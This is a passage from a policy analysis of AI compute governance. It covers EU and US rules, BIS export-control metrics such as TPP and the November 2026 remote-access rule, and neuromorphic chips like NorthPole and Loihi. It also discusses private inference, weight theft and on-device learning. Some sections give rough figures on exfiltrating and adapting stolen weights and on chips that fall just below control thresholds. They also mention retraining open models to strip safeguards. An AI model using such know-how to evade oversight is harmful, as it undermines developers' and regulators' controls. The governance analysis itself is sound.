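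Developers' duties depend least on the hardware. The EU requires a provider to estimate its training compute before a large run begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities, regardless of how the developer trained it. These rules work best for companies that release their models. A developer that trained a model secretly and used it only internally might not fall under the EU rules, which cover internal use only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. If the developer's revenue were below $500 million, it would also avoid the strictest duties in California and New York.

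## What follows for deployment and the spread of trained models

Cheap, low-power inference hardware could weaken rules on who may use AI models, because more people could run a model without renting chips from a cloud company. Today's neuromorphic chips don't have this effect. A consumer GPU can already run small open models, and one server with eight H100s can hold a trillion-parameter model that would need thousands of NorthPole cards. NorthPole does reveal a gap in US export controls, which are based mostly on arithmetic speed, while inference often depends more on memory.

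### How compute limits deployment

A developer trains a model once, but the model needs computation for every answer it gives afterward. Sastry and colleagues note that large-scale deployment, like training, often requires thousands of specialized chips in a data center. Whoever controls those chips therefore has some control over how people use trained models.

US export rules now depend heavily on cloud companies' ability to see who rents their chips and to refuse customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a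 license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under US arms embargoes.

The rule covers running models as well as training them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it can apply when the data center's customer is based outside China but provides AI models to a Chinese company. Suppliers must find out how the data center checks who owns and controls its customers. If the data center won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the restricted use. BIS also claims that earlier rules prohibited some of these arrangements, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable.

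Hardware also limits how many copies of a model can run. At 4 bits per weight, each copy takes eight H100s, so someone with only eight could run one. The 114,000 H100s needed to train the model in a 90-day reference run could later hold about 14,000 copies.

More computation during inference can also make the same model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try again. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 5 percent of its attempts, and a test program can recognize a correct solution. The chance of at least one success is 23 percent with 5 independent attempts and 92 percent with 50. If inference became ten times cheaper, 50 attempts would cost what 5 did before, although extra attempts don't help with a task that the model can never solve. Thresholds based on training computation don't count the computation used for these attempts.

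| Limit on deployment | How cheap, low-power inference hardware could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies can refuse customers | Customers could own enough hardware to run the model themselves |
| Each copy and each reasoning step costs money and electricity | The same budget would pay for more copies and longer reasoning |
| Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips | Useful inference chips could fall below the legal limits |

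NorthPole doesn't yet offer the large drop in cost that the second row requires. By the earlier estimate, its cards use about three times as much energy per token as Nvidia's low-power L4 when both run an 8-billion-parameter model for many users.

### Running an open model privately

Suppose someone downloads IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model and wants to use it without a cloud company knowing. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 4 GB. An RTX 4070, the consumer GPU in the SpiNNaker2 comparison, has 12 GB of memory and reads about 500 GB per second, so it could generate at most about 125 tokens per second for one user. IBM's NorthPole system would be about three times as fast, but it needs 84 cards and draws 10 kilowatts. The consumer GPU is fast enough for a single private user and much easier to hide.

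Loihi 2 is better suited to small devices, since it has run a 370-million-parameter model at low power. This could matter for a robot or drone that has to work offline. But that model scored only slightly above guessing on standard tests, so the chip doesn't yet give such devices a powerful language model.

The open models closest to the frontier are a bigger concern. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

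How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what researchers measure. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it warns that outside companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger on private tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models commercially successful.

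If the average lag of four months is right, a customer who can't use a closed model has to wait about that long for an open model of similar ability. The customer also needs hardware that can run it. For a trillion-parameter open model, eight H100s and their processors would draw about 6 kilowatts, while the 3,700 NorthPole cards in the lower of the earlier estimates would draw about 385 kilowatts.

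NorthPole therefore makes it harder to run a very large open model privately. A cheap chip with several hundred gigabytes of fast memory, neuromorphic or not, would make it easier, because users could avoid both cloud companies and expensive GPU servers.

### Closed models and stolen weights

Cheap inference hardware doesn't give anyone access to a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud provider's. Users only send text and get answers. To run the model on their own hardware, they would need stolen or leaked weights.

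A full 16-bit copy of the reference model's weights takes up 2 TB. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours, and a 4-bit copy would take a little over an hour. A developer can make theft harder by limiting how much data may leave its servers and how many employees can reach the weights. These measures work the same way whatever chip the thief plans to use.

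A thief who wanted to run a stolen model on NorthPole would probably need GPUs to adapt it first. Adapting a trillion-parameter model with 17 billion tokens, the number IBM used for Granite, would take about 10^23 FLOP, or 50,000 H100-hours at the average rate of Grok 4's GPUs. That would cost only about $100,000 by Epoch AI's figures, but holding the training state alone would require about 200 H100s. The thief could skip the adaptation and accept lower quality, or run the model on eight H100s instead.

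Distillation from a closed model's answers requires training hardware and enough access to the model, but not stolen weights. The model's developer can watch for customers who collect answers in bulk.

### How US export controls measure a chip

US export controls rate AI chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines speed with numerical precision. The definition in the Federal Register (2025) is

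TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the number of trillions of operations per second that manufacturers usually advertise. If the two inputs to the multiplication have different bit lengths, the longer one is used. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest TPP counts.

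BIS introduced this formula in 2023 after a commenter complained that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations" (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). For chips that can skip zeros, TPP uses the speed without skipping. The H100's listed peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore falls to 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The same principle would avoid the problem with Hala Point's advertised speed.

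The controls also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. Only circuits with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in most recent processes, count towards the area. The density limit makes it harder to avoid the controls by splitting a fast chip into several smaller ones.

Chips fall under the stricter category of control if they have

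- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A second category covers somewhat slower chips:

- those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and
- those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) mentions no change to these limits in the November 2026 rule. The rule mainly changes who needs a license. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that exporters already needed a license for about 40 countries, and BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports.

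### NorthPole under the export limits

IBM's 288-card rack can perform 60 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 208 trillion per card. NorthPole's TPP is that 208 multiplied by the bit length of 8, or about 1,670. At 4 bits the chip is twice as fast but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same. The chip covers about 800 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 2.1.

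| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Within the controlled range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,800 | Yes |
| NorthPole | 208 trillion | 1,670 | No |
| Loihi 2, at its advertised peak | 17 trillion | 139 | No |

NorthPole's TPP just reaches the 1,600 threshold, but its performance density is too low for the controls that apply at that level. The margin is fairly small, since a version that was 44 percent faster on the same chip area would have a TPP of 2,400 and fall into the second category.

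Other export rules could still apply to NorthPole, such as those based on who the buyer is. BIS also presumes that certain chips from advanced factories are controlled data-center chips unless the manufacturer or designer meets specific conditions. Holland & Knight note that designers headquartered in some countries, including Israel, can't get the automatic "authorized" status under the new rule. A startup in one of those countries could therefore have trouble getting a neuromorphic chip made, even if the chip was below the TPP limits.

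TPP is a poor measure of how fast a chip can generate text for one user, which depends mainly on how quickly it can read the model's weights. BIS has begun to consider DRAM, the ordinary memory that GPUs keep outside their arithmetic circuits. In January 2026, it moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China of chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, if the applicant meets certain conditions (BIS, 2026). According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the conditions include independent testing in the United States, and shipments to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial.

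A limit on DRAM bandwidth wouldn't cover NorthPole's main strength. The chip reads its weights at 13 TB per second, twice the January limit, but from on-chip memory that isn't DRAM. The separate US controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used with most AI GPUs, also don't directly affect NorthPole because it doesn't need that memory. A country that couldn't buy high-bandwidth memory might still be able to make a similar chip.

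The gap matters little in practice for frontier models so far. The November rule on data centers applies above a combined TPP of 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts this to about 750 H100s. Those GPUs could hold more than 90 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. NorthPole cards don't count towards the total because they aren't controlled chips. If they did, it would take about 7,200 cards to reach the threshold, and these could run at most two copies of the model.

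### Learning after release

A device that keeps learning after its release can become different from the version that passed a safety evaluation, and each copy can change in a different way. If 10,000 household robots each learned from their own owner, the manufacturer would have 10,000 versions to monitor.

In the experiments described earlier, the largest network that a neuromorphic chip trained by itself is the digit recognizer on Loihi, with 164,000 weights. Granite has about 49,000 times as many. The Loihi experiment also trained its network from scratch in a laboratory, so it doesn't show what happens to a tested product in use. The continual learning experiment with Loihi 2 is closer to that situation, but its full learning rule ran only in simulation.

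A device might need to adjust relatively few numbers to change a language model's behavior. Engineers often adapt a large model by leaving its weights fixed and training a small low-rank correction to each matrix, with the same structure as EGGROLL's random changes. Rank-1 corrections to 20 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 weights would need about 164,000 adjustable numbers. Calculating useful updates on the chip is harder, and nobody has demonstrated this for a language model on neuromorphic hardware.

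A model's behavior can also change after release without neuromorphic chips. Anyone with a suitable GPU can train an open model further, for example to make it refuse fewer requests. A product can also behave differently while its model's weights stay fixed, because it stores notes from earlier conversations or gets access to new tools. With on-chip learning, models would also change frequently without an engineer's involvement, possibly on devices that never connect to the internet.

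Manufacturers could limit this risk by letting the device change only a small part of the model. They could store the tested version in memory that the learning process can't overwrite, so the device could return to it after a failed check. This is straightforward on a digital chip, but an analog chip could restore the old weights only approximately.

### Chips, weights and access

One view is that inference hardware is becoming a more important point of control than training hardware. Once a capable model is public, a rule on training can't limit its use, but anyone who wants to run thousands of copies still needs thousands of chips. The November rule fits this view, since BIS justifies it by citing the danger of "training or running" advanced models. The rule can't do much about a small group with one server, because its threshold is about 750 H100s. Lowering the threshold to cover a single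 server would mean monitoring many ordinary businesses and researchers. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy.

There is strong evidence that neuromorphic chips are currently too rare to matter, though a company could expand production if it found a large market. Hala Point, the SpiNNaker2 machines in Dresden and Jülich, and IBM's NorthPole rack have a combined peak of about 250 quadrillion operations per second. If these are all 8-bit operations, their total TPP is about 2 million, equal to roughly 126 H100s and a sixth of the November rule's threshold for a single customer group. A rule written only for neuromorphic hardware would not cover conventional inference chips with a lot of on-chip memory, such as those from Groq and Cerebras, which raise the same questions and are already on sale.

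Others would rely mainly on protecting weights and controlling access. For closed models, this is the strongest approach, because a developer that protects the weights can still monitor users, refuse requests and withdraw the model. US export controls no longer directly support this approach. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule included a control on exporting certain model weights, but BIS never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026.

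The developer of an open model can control access only before release. It can test what the model would do if someone removed its safeguards, and withhold the weights if the result is too dangerous. After release, hardware controls can still limit how many copies people run, but only if they cover the chips that run the model well. BIS could improve its measure by including the capacity and speed of on-chip memory. It would also need to consider how many chips can work together, since a single NorthPole card can't hold even an 8-billion-parameter model.
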